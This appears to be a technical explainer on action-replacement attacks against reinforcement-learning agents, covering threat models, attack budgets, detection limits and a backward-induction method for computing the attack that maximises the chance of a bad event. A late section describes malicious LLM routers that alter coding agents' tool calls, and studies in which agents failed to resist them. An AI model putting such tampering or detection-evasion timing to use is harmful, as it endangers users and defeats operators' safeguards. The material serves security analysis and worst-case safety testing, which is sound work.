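# Action-replacement attacks on reinforcement-learning agents under a limited budget

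## How an agent learns, and where its actions can be replaced

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The program is called the *agent*, and whatever it acts on, such as a chessboard or a motorway, is its *environment*. In an action-replacement attack, the agent picks an action, an attacker swaps it for another, and the environment responds to the replacement. The attacker usually has a *budget*, a limit on the number of swaps, and may aim for a particular outcome, such as a collision.

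Real machines have a gap where this can happen. In the drones described in *ASGARD* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026), the control program writes commands such as roll and pitch into memory and the motors read them a moment later, so anyone who can overwrite that memory in between controls the motors. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) cites two demonstrations in which researchers with access to a car's internal network issued commands that overrode the driver. Those drivers were human, and studies of action replacement against learning agents have so far mostly used theorems and simulators.

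### States, actions and rewards

A robot vacuum cleaner is on an upstairs landing, heading back to its charging dock. The stairs run down from the south edge. If the floor is divided into squares, the robot's *state* is the square it is on, and its *actions* are moves north, south, east and west. The floor is polished, so a move goes as intended with probability 0.9 and otherwise sends the robot in one of the other three directions. *Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards* (Majadas, García and Fernández, 2021) uses the same slip in its experiments on a 20-by-20 grid. The *transition probabilities* are the chances of reaching each next state, given the current state and action. Reaching the dock earns a *reward* of 1 and everything else earns 0. An *episode* ends when the robot docks, falls down the stairs or uses up the H moves its battery allows.

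This arrangement is called a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A *policy*, written π, gives the probability that the robot chooses each action in each state at each step.

The *value function* V is the reward the agent can expect from a given state onwards if it follows its policy. The *action-value function* Q is the same expectation when the agent first takes some particular action and follows the policy afterwards. Liu and Lai (2021), in *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning*, write them, for step h of an episode, as

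$$V_h^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h'=h}^{H} r_{h'}\;\middle|\;s_h=s,\ \pi\right]$$

$$Q_h^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h'=h}^{H} r_{h'}\;\middle|\;s_h=s,\ a_h=a,\ \pi\right]$$

where $r_{h'}$ is the reward at step h′ and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance. Suppose the robot has reached a square right beside the stairs. Going east along the edge is the short way to the dock and has a Q of 0.8. Turning north takes the robot the long way round, with a Q of 0.6, because the battery sometimes gives out. Since docking earns 1 and nothing else earns anything, these values are simply the chances of docking.

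The robot does not start out with these numbers. It has to estimate them from what happens, and that requires *exploration*, which means trying actions that do not currently look best. A common recipe, ε-greedy, takes the best-looking action with probability 1 − ε and a random one with probability ε. Exploration costs reward, as do early mistakes, and *regret* adds up the bill. Over K episodes it is

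$$\mathrm{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[V_1^{*}(s_1^k)-V_1^{\pi^k}(s_1^k)\right]$$

that is, the value of the best possible policy minus the value of the policy the agent actually used, summed over episodes. If regret grows more slowly than the total number of steps, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. That is the usual mark of a good learner. It is also the property on which Liu and Lai's attacks rely, because an agent that learns efficiently from honest experience learns just as efficiently from corrupted experience.

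### One step under attack

On the square beside the stairs, the robot chooses *a*, east, but the attacker sends *a′*, south, in its place. The environment receives only *a′*, so it draws the reward and the next state from the probabilities for south. The robot observes both and records them as the result of east. In Liu and Lai's model, the agent does not know that an attacker exists, and its record of this step does not include south.

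Replacing the action immediately changes the robot's trajectory. Here, replacing east with south raises its chance of going down the stairs from about one in thirty, due to slipping, to nine in ten. The same swap in the middle of the landing has almost no effect, since the robot sees where it is and moves back on the next step. In *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) call this a correcting force and expect it to make attacks on actions weaker than attacks on what the agent sees.

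Their own results show that the correcting force can fail. They trained a second policy to add a change to the actions of an already trained navigation agent, without altering its observations. In the simpler of two simulated tasks, the agent reached the attacker's goal about 11 times per 1,000-step episode and its own goal less than once. In the other task it reached each about five times, but most of the attacking policies had trained poorly there, so the closer score is weak evidence of the agent's ability to recover. This attacker could also interfere at every step. An attacker limited to a few swaps would do better to use them in places like the edge of the stairs, where the agent has no chance to correct its course on the next step.

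If the robot is still learning, the swap also teaches it something false. Majadas and colleagues use a standard update with a learning rate of 0.125, which moves the old estimate an eighth of the way towards the newest result:

new estimate = 0.875 × old estimate + 0.125 × newest result

A fall ends the episode with no reward, so the newest result is 0. The robot's estimate for east drops from 0.8 to 0.70 after one fall, then to 0.61, then to 0.54. After three falls, east ranks below north, whose estimate is 0.6, so the robot takes the long way round except when it explores. The short way is no worse than it was before, and the estimate for south, the move that caused the falls, has not changed.

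All of this depends on the robot logging *a* and not *a′*. Had it logged south, it would have learned something true about south. Sun, Huo and Huang (2020), in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, note that if the agent picks east and the attacker executes south, the resulting record is the same as if the agent had gone south and the attacker had then changed the log to read "east". Sun and colleagues regard changing the log as trivial to defend against, because the agent can compare the log with its own choices. Replacing the action before it is executed passes that check, because the log still shows the action the agent chose.

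### Other things an attacker could corrupt

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) surveyed the field in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and found that most attacks target the agent's view of its state, while relatively few target rewards or actions. Corruption anywhere in the loop tends to spread. For example, a corrupted action can change the next state and the reward, and through them the policy (*New Challenges in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). Even so, what an attacker can do depends a good deal on which part of the loop they attack.

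Changing *observations* makes the agent misjudge its state. The robot's sensors show it in the middle of the landing when it is beside the stairs, and the action it chooses takes it over the edge. It cannot correct the mistake because it has no accurate information about where it is.

Changing *rewards* falsifies the robot's score without interfering with its movements. When Majadas and colleagues flipped the sign of the reward at goal squares with a probability above 0.4, every learned policy was wrong. A policy that has finished learning no longer uses rewards, so this kind of attack cannot affect it.

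Changing the *environment* means altering the transition probabilities or the true rewards. Sun and colleagues give the example of a mouse learning to find the cheese in a maze where somebody has added a second piece. After the second piece is removed, the mouse still goes to where it was. They consider this kind of attack more powerful than corrupting observations or actions, and harder to defend against.

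Liu and Lai describe an attacker who can only replace actions as more restricted than one who poisons observations or the environment, because the robot still experiences only what some available move would really have produced. But *Optimal Actuator Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rates attacks on actuators as harder to detect than attacks on sensors, because they do not directly affect the observations. Salehi and Pattabiraman likewise note that a drone's control policy, and any check on its inputs, still look normal during the attack. A robot that chose east and finds itself one square to the south does have some evidence that something went wrong, but on a polished floor that happens once in thirty moves even without an attack.

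### Agents in use and agents in training

Replacing the actions of a *fixed policy*, one that no longer changes, alters the agent's behaviour but not the policy itself. When the replacements stop, the agent behaves as it did before, provided the machine still works. Tampering during training, by contrast, affects the later states and rewards and therefore the final control policy, as Luo, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning*. The agent continues to follow that altered policy after the attack ends.

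The vocabulary roughly follows this split. *Action poisoning*, the name Liu and Lai gave their class of attacks, usually means replacement during training. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also uses the term this way, and calls an attack "action poisoning only" when the attacker overrides actions but does not change the rewards. Lee and colleagues note that engineers who work on computer-controlled physical systems use the term *actuation attacks*. This broader term includes blocking commands, replaying old ones and injecting false data, and it applies whether or not the controller learns.

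*Action perturbation* adds a bounded change to a continuous action, whereas action replacement can substitute any other available action. In an example of perturbation from Sun and colleagues, a command to steer 90 degrees left becomes one to steer 100 degrees left.

Attackers also have different goals. Luo and colleagues compare six methods of manipulating actions, including their own. Five are designed to lower the agent's reward or teach it a policy the attacker chooses, and the sixth, by Lee and colleagues, is designed to bring the agent to a particular state.

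### The bad event

A fall down the stairs is an outcome of that last sort, a *bad event*, which is defined in advance and either happens during an episode or does not. "The robot enters the stairwell within H steps" is a bad event, but "the robot drives badly" is too vague to qualify. The *event probability* is the chance that the bad event happens in one episode. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* (2022) writes the probability of a collision within the first 100 steps as $P(F_{\leq 100}\,collision)$, using a formal language that lets software compute it from a model of the system.

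Expected reward is a poor substitute for this number. Suppose the short way along the stairs ends at the dock in 80% of episodes and in a fall in 16%, while the long way ends at the dock in 60% and in a fall in 1%. An agent that maximises expected reward takes the short way and falls sixteen times as often as it would on the long way. For an attacker, too, the swaps that reduce the reward most may not be the ones that make the event most likely. Sending the robot round in circles until its battery dies, for example, cuts the reward to zero without causing a fall.

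Researchers on safe reinforcement learning often track *costs* separately and limit the expected total. This comes closer, but the expected cost can still differ from the probability of a bad event. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints* (2020) assigns a cost of 1 to every state that violates a safety rule, so an episode's total is zero exactly when no violation occurs, and otherwise it also depends on how long the violation lasts. Suppose the bad event is entering a danger strip beside the stairs. One robot enters the strip in 1% of episodes and stays for ten steps; another enters in 10% of episodes and leaves after one step. Both have an expected cost of 0.1, but the second robot is ten times as likely to enter the strip. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly cautions that its own constraint limits expected accumulated cost and does not guarantee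 that every run stays under the limit. For safety-critical uses, *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers it more suitable to require that the whole trajectory stay inside a safe set.

Limiting the expected number of unsafe steps also limits the event probability, which is the chance of at least one unsafe step, but the converse does not hold. For an episode of H steps and a tolerated event probability δ, *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns a cost of 1 − δ/H to each unsafe step and −δ/H to each safe step. An episode with N unsafe steps has a total cost of N − δ, so requiring the expected total to be at most zero means $\mathbb{E}[N]\leq\delta$. The event probability can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so it is at most δ too. The lingering robot is a counterexample to the converse, because it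 is well within a 5% limit on event probability but exceeds a limit of 0.05 on the expected number of unsafe steps.

Counting the event at most once per episode removes the difference. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) assigns a cost of 1 to any action that leads to a failure state and 0 to every other action, and equates the expected total cost with the probability of failure. The two are equal if failure ends the episode, or if the state records that failure has already happened. The event probability is then a value function with cost in place of reward, so V and Q apply to it unchanged. The attacker's gain, called the *uplift*, is the event probability under attack minus the event probability without it.

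## What the attacker can see, change and spend

A *threat model* sets out what an attacker can do and what they want. For the robot on the landing, it has four parts: how the attacker reaches the commands (access), what they know about the robot and the floor (knowledge), what they want to happen (aim) and how much they may interfere (budget). Published attacks differ on all four, so their success rates are often not comparable.

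### Access

To replace a command, the attacker has to control something between the policy and the wheels. This could be the motor controller, the link that carries commands to it, or *middleware*, the software that passes messages between a machine's programs. Liu and Lai point out that their attacker only has to hijack the communication between agent and environment, without altering either. But Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) note in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* that an attacker may be unable to change the victim's observations or actions directly in well-protected systems such as air traffic control. They study an attacker who instead controls a second agent in the same environment, such as a drone that interferes with the radar.

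Access also determines whether the attacker sees the agent's choice before acting. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, divide each time step into four exchanges: the environment takes on a state, the agent receives an observation, the environment receives an action, and the agent receives a reward. An attacker who targets actions intervenes at the third exchange, after the agent has chosen, and picks a replacement from a feasible set that may depend on the state, the observation and the chosen action. For example, a robot's wheels might be unable to go from full speed forwards to full speed backwards in one step.

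An attacker who cannot see the agent's chosen action before replacing it may waste a swap. If the attacker wants a robot to go south from a certain square, the robot may sometimes do so by itself while exploring, and an attacker who sees this can save the swap for later. If the robot has a fixed policy and always goes east on that square, an attacker who already knows the policy gains nothing by looking first.

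Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, also assume that the victim cannot measure the executed action and calculates its reward from the state and the action it chose, so the reward never reveals a swap. This assumption fits a robot whose reward includes a fixed penalty for each move it orders, but not one whose penalty depends on a meter reading of the energy used. They also prove an upper limit on the damage, which depends on how differently the available actions affect the next state. If all actions have nearly the same effect, even an attacker with complete control of the commands can do almost no damage.

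### Knowledge

A *white-box* attacker knows at least one of the environment, the agent's algorithm and its policy. The attack in *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Ghadai and colleagues, 2019) requires access to the agent's stream of actions, its neural network and its training environment, which the attacker uses to simulate what comes next. A *black-box* attacker starts with no knowledge of the environment, algorithm or policy and observes only states, actions and rewards. An attacker with *query access* is in between, able to give the policy a state and see which action it picks, but not to inspect the policy itself. Surveys such as that of Wu and colleagues call intermediate cases "gray-box".

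McMahan and colleagues and Russo and Proutiere both show that attacking a fixed policy is itself a Markov decision process, in which the state includes the action the agent has just chosen. An attacker who has the transition probabilities and the policy can compute the best attack by planning, and one who lacks them can learn it by running an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm against the victim.

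That practice is hard to get with a real robot. McMahan and colleagues treat each new episode as an attack on a fresh victim with the same policy, which is easy to arrange in a simulator. In the landing example, somebody has to carry the robot back up the stairs after every successful attack, and its owner will probably become suspicious before the attacker has learned which squares matter. A black-box attacker therefore needs less information than a white-box attacker but many more attempts on the victim, unless they can practise on a good simulator or an identical robot.

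### Aim

McMahan and colleagues express the attacker's aim as a reward function *g*. An attacker who wants to lower the agent's reward *r* sets *g* = −*r*. One who wants to impose a target policy sets *g* to 1 whenever the agent chooses the action that policy prescribes, and to 0 otherwise. Requiring an exact match is impractical when actions are continuous, so Luo and colleagues accept any action within a set distance of the target. In their 2020 attack, Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues aimed to bring the agent to a target state, which it could reach many times in an episode.

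If the attacker wants to cause a bad event, *g* has to count that event once per episode, like the failure cost described earlier. McMahan and colleagues also discount later rewards, which makes an early fall worth more than a late one, so an attacker who wants to maximise the probability of the event has to drop the discount. In *Secure Planning Against Stealthy Attacks via Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bozkurt, Wang and Pajic (2020) write the robot's task as a logical formula, such as "never enter an unsafe state", and their attacker tries to minimise the probability that the robot satisfies it. For that formula, this is the same as maximising the probability that the robot enters an unsafe state.

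An attacker with a single swap may have to choose between these aims. Suppose the robot crosses a strip of carpet, where it never slips, on its way to the stairs. A cupboard beside the carpet has a sill too high for the robot to climb back over. Without an attack, the robot docks in 80% of episodes and falls in 16%. If the attacker uses the swap at the stairs, it sends the robot down them with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot with roughly its usual chances.

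| Swap | Docks | Falls | Uplift (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 16% | 0 |
| Into the cupboard | 0% | 0% | −16 |
| Down the stairs | 8% | 91.6% | +75.6 |

An attacker who minimises reward picks the cupboard, and so makes a fall less likely than if they had left the robot alone.

### Seven kinds of budget

Let $c_t$ be 1 if the attacker replaces the action at step *t* and 0 if not, and let $C_k$ be the number of replacements in episode *k*. An attacker may face any of the following limits.

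| Budget | Limit | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Replacements per episode | $C_k\leq B$ in every episode | Placing all *B* at the most damaging steps |
| Replacements over all training | $\sum_k C_k\leq B$ | Spending everything on the first episodes |
| Expected number | $\mathbb{E}[C_k]\leq B$ | Replacing every action in a few episodes and none in the rest |
| Long-run frequency | $\limsup_{n\to\infty}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}c_t\leq f$ | Replacing every action in any one episode |
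| Chance of control | Control with probability ε at each step | Many more replacements than average, at random times |
| Size of a perturbation | $\lVert\delta_t\rVert\leq b$ for a change $\delta_t$ to the action | A small change at every step |
| Corrupted episodes | $C_k>0$ in at most *M* episodes | Replacing every action in those *M* |

Liu and Lai use the sum in the second row as the attack cost. They try to make it grow more slowly than the total number of steps, but set no fixed cap. The same total can be distributed very unevenly across episodes. Five thousand replacements over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps average five per episode, but an attacker could make them all by replacing every action in the first 50 episodes.

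It also matters whether the attacker can save unspent budget. In *Optimal Cost Constrained Adversarial Attacks For Multiple Agent Systems* (2023), unspent budget carries over to later steps, whereas in *Camouflage Adversarial Attacks on Multiple Agent Systems* (2024), the budget refills at every step, as it might for an attacker whose battery keeps recharging. An attacker who can save can wait until the robot reaches the stairs, so calculating the best attack requires tracking the remaining budget.

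Some of these limits come from attacks on things other than executed actions. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) caps the average cost of deceiving an agent about how its environment behaves. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) fixes the fraction of steps at which an attacker corrupts the reward (40% in one set of experiments). *TrojanTO* (2025) counts the corrupted trajectories (records of whole episodes) in a backdoor attack, which trains a model to misbehave when a trigger appears.

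A larger budget does not always increase the damage. In the worked example from *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems*, regret stopped rising once the budget reached 0.711. On one task in *TrojanTO*, the average success rate was 0.65 with 10 corrupted trajectories and 0.61 with 1,000.

Size limits apply to action perturbation. Lee, Ghadai and colleagues limit the size of the change either at each step or over a window of steps. *SAJA* (2025) splits a size limit between states and actions in a multi-agent system, and reports that changes of 0.03 to each did about as much harm as a change of 0.08 to the actions alone. Adding the two parts assumes a unit of change to a state is comparable to a unit of change to an action, which may not be true. Size has no obvious meaning for a choice among north, south, east and west, since south is no further from east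 than north is.

### Five on average and five at most

Suppose an attacker gains control of each of an episode's 100 steps independently with probability 0.05, and always changes the action when in control. The attacker then replaces five actions per episode on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. The attacker makes six or more replacements, which a cap of five would prevent, in 38% of episodes, ten or more in about 3%, and none in 0.6%.

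If the bad event takes six replacements, at any point in the episode, the capped attacker can never cause it, while the attacker with random control causes it 38% of the time. But if timing matters, the capped attacker has a large advantage. At the stairs, it can raise the chance of a fall from 16% to 91.6% with a single replacement on the right square. The attacker with random control makes five replacements on average, but has only a 5% chance of being in control on that square. If replacements elsewhere have no effect, it raises the chance of a fall only to 19.8%.

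A limit on an average lets the attacker concentrate its replacements. If the limit is an expected five replacements per 100-step episode, the attacker could replace all 100 actions in one episode out of every twenty and leave the others alone. A limit of 5% on the long-run frequency is looser still, because a burst of any finite length doesn't change an average over an endless run of steps.

### Partial control

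Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues treat the chance of control as a budget in its own right. They have in mind a hijacking that meets resistance, so that the hijacked agent sometimes obeys the attacker and sometimes carries on as before. At each step, its behaviour is a mixture:

$$\pi(\cdot\mid s)=(1-\epsilon)\,\hat{\pi}(\cdot\mid s)+\epsilon\,\tilde{\pi}(\cdot\mid s)$$

Here $\hat{\pi}$ is the agent's original policy, $\tilde{\pi}$ is the attacker's, and ε ranges from 0 (no attack) to 1 (full control). The attacker's policy depends on the state, not on the action the agent was about to take. In this setting, the hijacked agent is an opponent or partner of the victim. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor had used the same mixture of policies in 2019 for an attacker who interferes with the victim's own actions, the case relevant to action replacement.

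Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues prove that an attacker with budget ε can change the victim's value by at most 2ε/(1 − γ)², where γ is the *discount factor*, the weight of each step's reward relative to the step before. Rewards in their model lie between 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.99 the victim's value can never exceed 100. At that γ, the bound is informative only when ε is below 0.005, or one step in 200. At ε = 0.05, for example, the bound is 1,000. They acknowledge that it may be loose, especially when γ is close to 1.

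A small ε can still be dangerous, partly because the agent is exposed repeatedly. If the robot follows the edge of the stairs for ten squares, an attacker with a 5% chance of control at each step has a 40% chance of swapping at least one action there.

A small ε also keeps the states the agents visit close to normal, which makes the attack harder to spot. In simulated robot sumo matches, the attacks Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues designed this way won as often as unrestricted attacks and were much stealthier.

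### Where a limit could come from

An attacker who controls the motors can replace every command, so a limit of five replacements needs some outside justification.

The risk of detection is one possible reason for a limited budget. Bozkurt and colleagues describe an alarm that goes off if a robot makes more than one unintended move within four steps. If the robot slips 10% of the time, the chance of this in any four-step window is 5.2% even without an attacker, and the robot runs for 47 steps on average before a false alarm. An attacker who wants to avoid the alarm can cause one visible deviation in each window, or none if the robot has just slipped. This limits the rate of replacements, and could allow as many as 25 over 100 steps.

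It also gives little protection against irreversible events. Bozkurt and colleagues consider a bolder attacker who accepts detection if the robot can no longer complete its task afterwards. At the stairs, one deviation is enough to cause this.

Russo and Proutiere argue that limiting the size of a change does not make an attack hard to detect, because detection depends on the detector and on how the environment responds. They limit the statistical evidence that the attack leaves behind. On the polished floor, a robot that chose east is 27 times as likely to end up one square south under a swap as without one. Russo and Proutiere average the logarithms of such ratios over the steps of an attack to get an *information rate*:

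$$I(\pi,\phi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(P^{\phi}(s,a),\,P(s,a)\right)\right]$$

where φ is the attacker's policy, $P$ and $P^{\phi}$ are the probabilities of the next state without and with the attack, and KL is the expected logarithm of their ratio when the attack is under way.

For a swap from east to south, KL is about 2.86. Suppose the robot reaches the stairs once every 100 steps, the attacker always makes the swap there, and someone puts the robot back after each fall. The information rate is then about 0.029 per step. Russo and Proutiere use a formula that is exact only in the limit of very rare false alarms. It implies that even the best detector that averages one false alarm per 10,000 steps needs roughly 320 steps, or about three visits to the stairs, to notice the attack. By then the robot has probably fallen more than once. The information rate is a good measure of long-running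 interference, but an attacker who needs only one swap can accept a high rate.

If the robot never slipped, a single swapped action would prove tampering. Russo and Proutiere therefore limit their stealthy attacker to replacements whose results the agent's own action could have produced.

The budget could also reflect limited access time. If a radio link carries ten commands a second, an attacker who hijacks it for two seconds can replace twenty consecutive commands but cannot spread them over the episode. With a faulty or contested connection, the attacker has something closer to a fixed chance of control at each step, which is what some methods assume when training agents to handle random loss of control. Lee, Ghadai and colleagues suggest that a limit on the size of changes to the agent's actions could reflect the energy needed to influence an actuator.

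A fixed number of replacements, to be used whenever the attacker likes, makes more sense as a way to test a policy than as a natural consequence of any of these constraints. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) studies a strategy's *breaking point*, the number of disturbances it takes for the strategy to miss its required probability of safety. Some borderline cases have no breaking point, because the probability gets closer to the threshold with each further disturbance but never reaches it.

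### Altered commands in practice

The car demonstrations mentioned earlier did not involve a learned policy. For software agents there is more direct evidence.

A language-model agent acts through *tool calls*, which are instructions to do things like run a command or edit a file. A program on the user's computer carries them out. Many users reach the model through a *router*, an intermediary that connects them to several model providers. The router sits between the model and that program, just as the attacker sits between the robot's policy and its wheels. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that if somebody tampers with a tool call, the agent executes the altered version, and it cannot tell whether the router passed on the model's exact response.

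*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 paid routers and 400 free ones and found nine that injected malicious code. Two routers used triggers designed to evade detection. Such selective tampering is the nearest real counterpart to a budget, since the attacker gives up some chances to attack in order to stay hidden.

That survey identified malicious routers but did not track what users' agents did with the altered responses. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in the laboratory in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, using four coding agents and 400 malicious samples. Without extra protection, the agents' defence success rate was 0% for every type of tampering tested. In one type, the router replaced the model's response with the attacker's tool call, which is action replacement in the strict sense. In another, it kept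 the original calls and added one. Lists of permitted actions and a review by a second language model helped, but neither fully prevented the attacks.

These results make the access assumption more credible. They provide less support for budgeted attacks, because Fu and colleagues measured whether tampering changed what the agent did, not how few changes an attacker would need. A router is also more powerful than an attacker who can only replace actions, because it handles traffic in both directions and can also change the results the model sees.

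## Computing the attack that makes a bad event most likely

An attacker who knows the transition probabilities and the agent's fixed policy can compute the best use of every replacement in advance, without practising on the agent, by working backwards from the last step of the episode. No attacker with the same access and budget can make the bad event more likely, so the agent's owner can use the same computation to find the event's highest possible probability under such an attack.

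### Working backwards

Let $W_h(s,b)$ be the highest event probability an attacker can achieve from state s at step h with b replacements left. Suppose the attacker has already worked out these values for step h + 1. At step h the agent chooses an action a, and the attacker sees it and has two options.

If the attacker leaves the action alone, the environment moves to a next state s′ with the usual probabilities and the budget stays at b:

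$$L_h(s,a,b)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,W_{h+1}(s',b)$$

If the attacker replaces the action, they can pick whichever a′ serves them best, but they have one replacement fewer from then on:

$$R_h(s,b)=\max_{a'}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a')\,W_{h+1}(s',b-1)$$

The attacker takes the larger of the two. Since the policy may choose any of several actions, the value of the state is the average over them:

$$W_h(s,b)=\sum_a \pi_h(a\mid s)\,\max\{L_h(s,a,b),\,R_h(s,b)\}$$

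The calculation starts from the cases where the outcome is already known. W is 1 if the bad event has happened, whatever the step and budget, and 0 if the episode has ended without it, either because the robot has docked or because step H has passed. When b is 0, only the first option is available, so $W_1(s_1,0)$ is the ordinary probability of the event, and $W_1(s_1,B)-W_1(s_1,0)$ is the largest increase in that probability that an attacker can cause with budget B.

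R does not depend on a, because the environment never receives a. The attacker therefore needs only one best replacement for each state, step and budget, unless a physical limit rules out some swaps. Whether a swap is worth making does depend on a, so the attacker benefits from seeing the agent's choice first.

The work grows at most in proportion to $H(B+1)|S|^2|A|$, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A|$ the number of actions. On a 20-by-20 landing, with 100 moves and a budget of five, the table has 240,000 entries. Each takes about 16 multiplications, since each of the four actions leads to at most four squares, so a laptop can fill in the table in under a second. Trying every choice of five steps out of 100 would mean comparing about 75 million schedules, and a schedule fixed in advance can't react to where the robot goes.

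The state has to include the remaining budget b because the square and the step do not determine what the attacker can still do. In two episodes, the robot can reach the same square at the same step, but the attacker may have one replacement left in the first and none in the second. The robot's chance of falling differs between them, and so does the attacker's best decision. Given the square, the step and b, the attacker needs no other information about how the robot got there.

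### A walker on a path that narrows

A walker takes three steps. The path ahead at each step is independently narrow with probability 0.3 or wide with probability 0.7, and the attacker sees which it is before the step. If the attacker replaces the walker's action, the walker falls with probability 0.8 on a narrow path and 0.1 on a wide one. If the attacker leaves the action alone, the step is safe.

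Let $w_n(b)$ be the highest probability of a fall with n steps to go and b replacements left, just before chance decides the width of the path. For b of at least 1, the recursion becomes

$$w_n(b)=0.3\max\{w_{n-1}(b),\;0.8+0.2\,w_{n-1}(b-1)\}+0.7\max\{w_{n-1}(b),\;0.1+0.9\,w_{n-1}(b-1)\}$$

In each pair of brackets, the first number is the value of waiting. The second is the chance of a fall now, plus the chance that the walker stays upright and falls later.

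With one step left, the attacker has no reason to save its budget, so it replaces the action on either kind of path. The walker then falls with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31.

With two steps to go and one replacement, the attacker uses it immediately if the path is narrow, because that gives a 0.8 probability of the bad event, compared with 0.31 from waiting until the last step. If the path is wide, attacking immediately gives only 0.1, so the attacker waits. The overall probability of the bad event is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.31 = 0.457. An attacker with two replacements can attack both steps, which gives 0.862 if the path is narrow at the first step and 0.379 if it is wide, or 0.524 on average.

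The same procedure gives the bottom row of this table:

| Steps to go | No replacements | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.310 | 0.310 | 0.310 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.457 | 0.524 | 0.524 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.560 | 0.634 | 0.671 |

The attacker always strikes on a narrow first step, but on a wide one the decision depends on the budget. With one replacement, waiting is worth 0.457 and striking 0.1. With three, the attacker has a replacement for every step and no reason to save one, so striking is worth 0.572 and waiting 0.524.

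With two replacements, the attacker does slightly better by waiting. Saving both for the last two steps gives a 0.524 probability of a fall. If the attacker strikes now, the walker falls at once with probability 0.1 and otherwise faces one replacement over the last two steps, so the total probability of a fall is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.457 = 0.511. Striking now would be better only if the chance of an immediate fall were above about 12%.

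### The value of timing

If the attacker always uses its single replacement on the first step, the walker falls with probability 0.31. With the best timing, this probability rises to 0.560. The attacker waits for a narrow step, but uses the replacement on the last step even if that step is wide. At least one of the three steps is narrow with probability 0.657, and these cases contribute 0.526 to the probability of a fall. The cases where all three steps are wide contribute the other 0.034.

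Here, an attacker with one replacement gains more from choosing when to use it than from having a second. Replacing the actions at the first two steps without looking at the path causes the bad event with probability 0.524, which is lower than an attacker with one replacement achieves by watching the path and waiting for the right step. Choosing when to attack adds 0.25 to the probability with one replacement, 0.11 with two, and nothing with three, since an attacker with three can attack every step.

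This advantage exists only because some steps are more dangerous than others. If an attacked step carried a 0.31 chance of a fall on any path, the timing of a single replacement wouldn't matter. A longer walk increases the advantage because the path is more likely to narrow at some point. Over ten steps, one well-timed replacement gives a 0.780 chance of a fall with the same budget.

The first replacement raises the chance of a fall by 0.560, the second by 0.074 and the third by 0.037. Later replacements add less because one replacement can cause the fall by itself, and a patient attacker saves it for the step where it is most likely to work.

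The added effect of each replacement doesn't diminish in every environment. Suppose the robot on the landing is one row in from the edge, so it must move south twice to fall. It has two moves left and never chooses south itself. Without an attack, the probability that it slips twice and falls down the stairs is about 0.1%. One replacement raises this to 3%, since the robot still has to slip once. Two replacements raise it to 81%. An owner who tested the robot against only one replacement would wrongly conclude that it was close to safe.

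### How many replacements it takes

The calculation can also start from a required level of safety and find the smallest budget that defeats it. This budget is the breaking point introduced earlier, and *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* gives methods for computing it. The paper's motivating example is a drone that can fly to its target close to some trees or take a path with more room. Treating the wind as random noise averages over gusts, which hides how fragile the path by the trees is. Assuming the worst possible wind at all times can rule out efficient routes unnecessarily. Counting the gusts needed to cause a failure is a compromise between the two.

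The model is a *stochastic game*, which is a Markov decision process with a second player. That player can be an opponent or any part of the environment whose behaviour isn't random. The model also includes disturbances, which are extra moves that can override the agent's choice. Each disturbance has its own transition probabilities, so it can have effects that none of the agent's actions have, such as blowing a drone sideways. Action replacement is the case where the disturbances have the same effects as the agent's other actions. When the agent follows a fixed strategy, a single adversary controls both the second player and the disturbances, so the result is pessimistic if the game contains another party that doesn't want to harm the agent.

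To impose a limit of k disturbances, the method *unfolds* the game into k + 1 layers. Each state s becomes a set of pairs (s, i), where i is the number of disturbances left. When the agent picks action a in (s, i), the game moves to an intermediate state (s, i, a). The attacker then either lets the action through, which keeps the game in layer i, or disturbs it, which moves the game to layer i − 1. In layer 0, the attacker cannot disturb any actions. This is the same construction as the W table, with i in place of b, and the intermediate state is where the attacker compares L and R.

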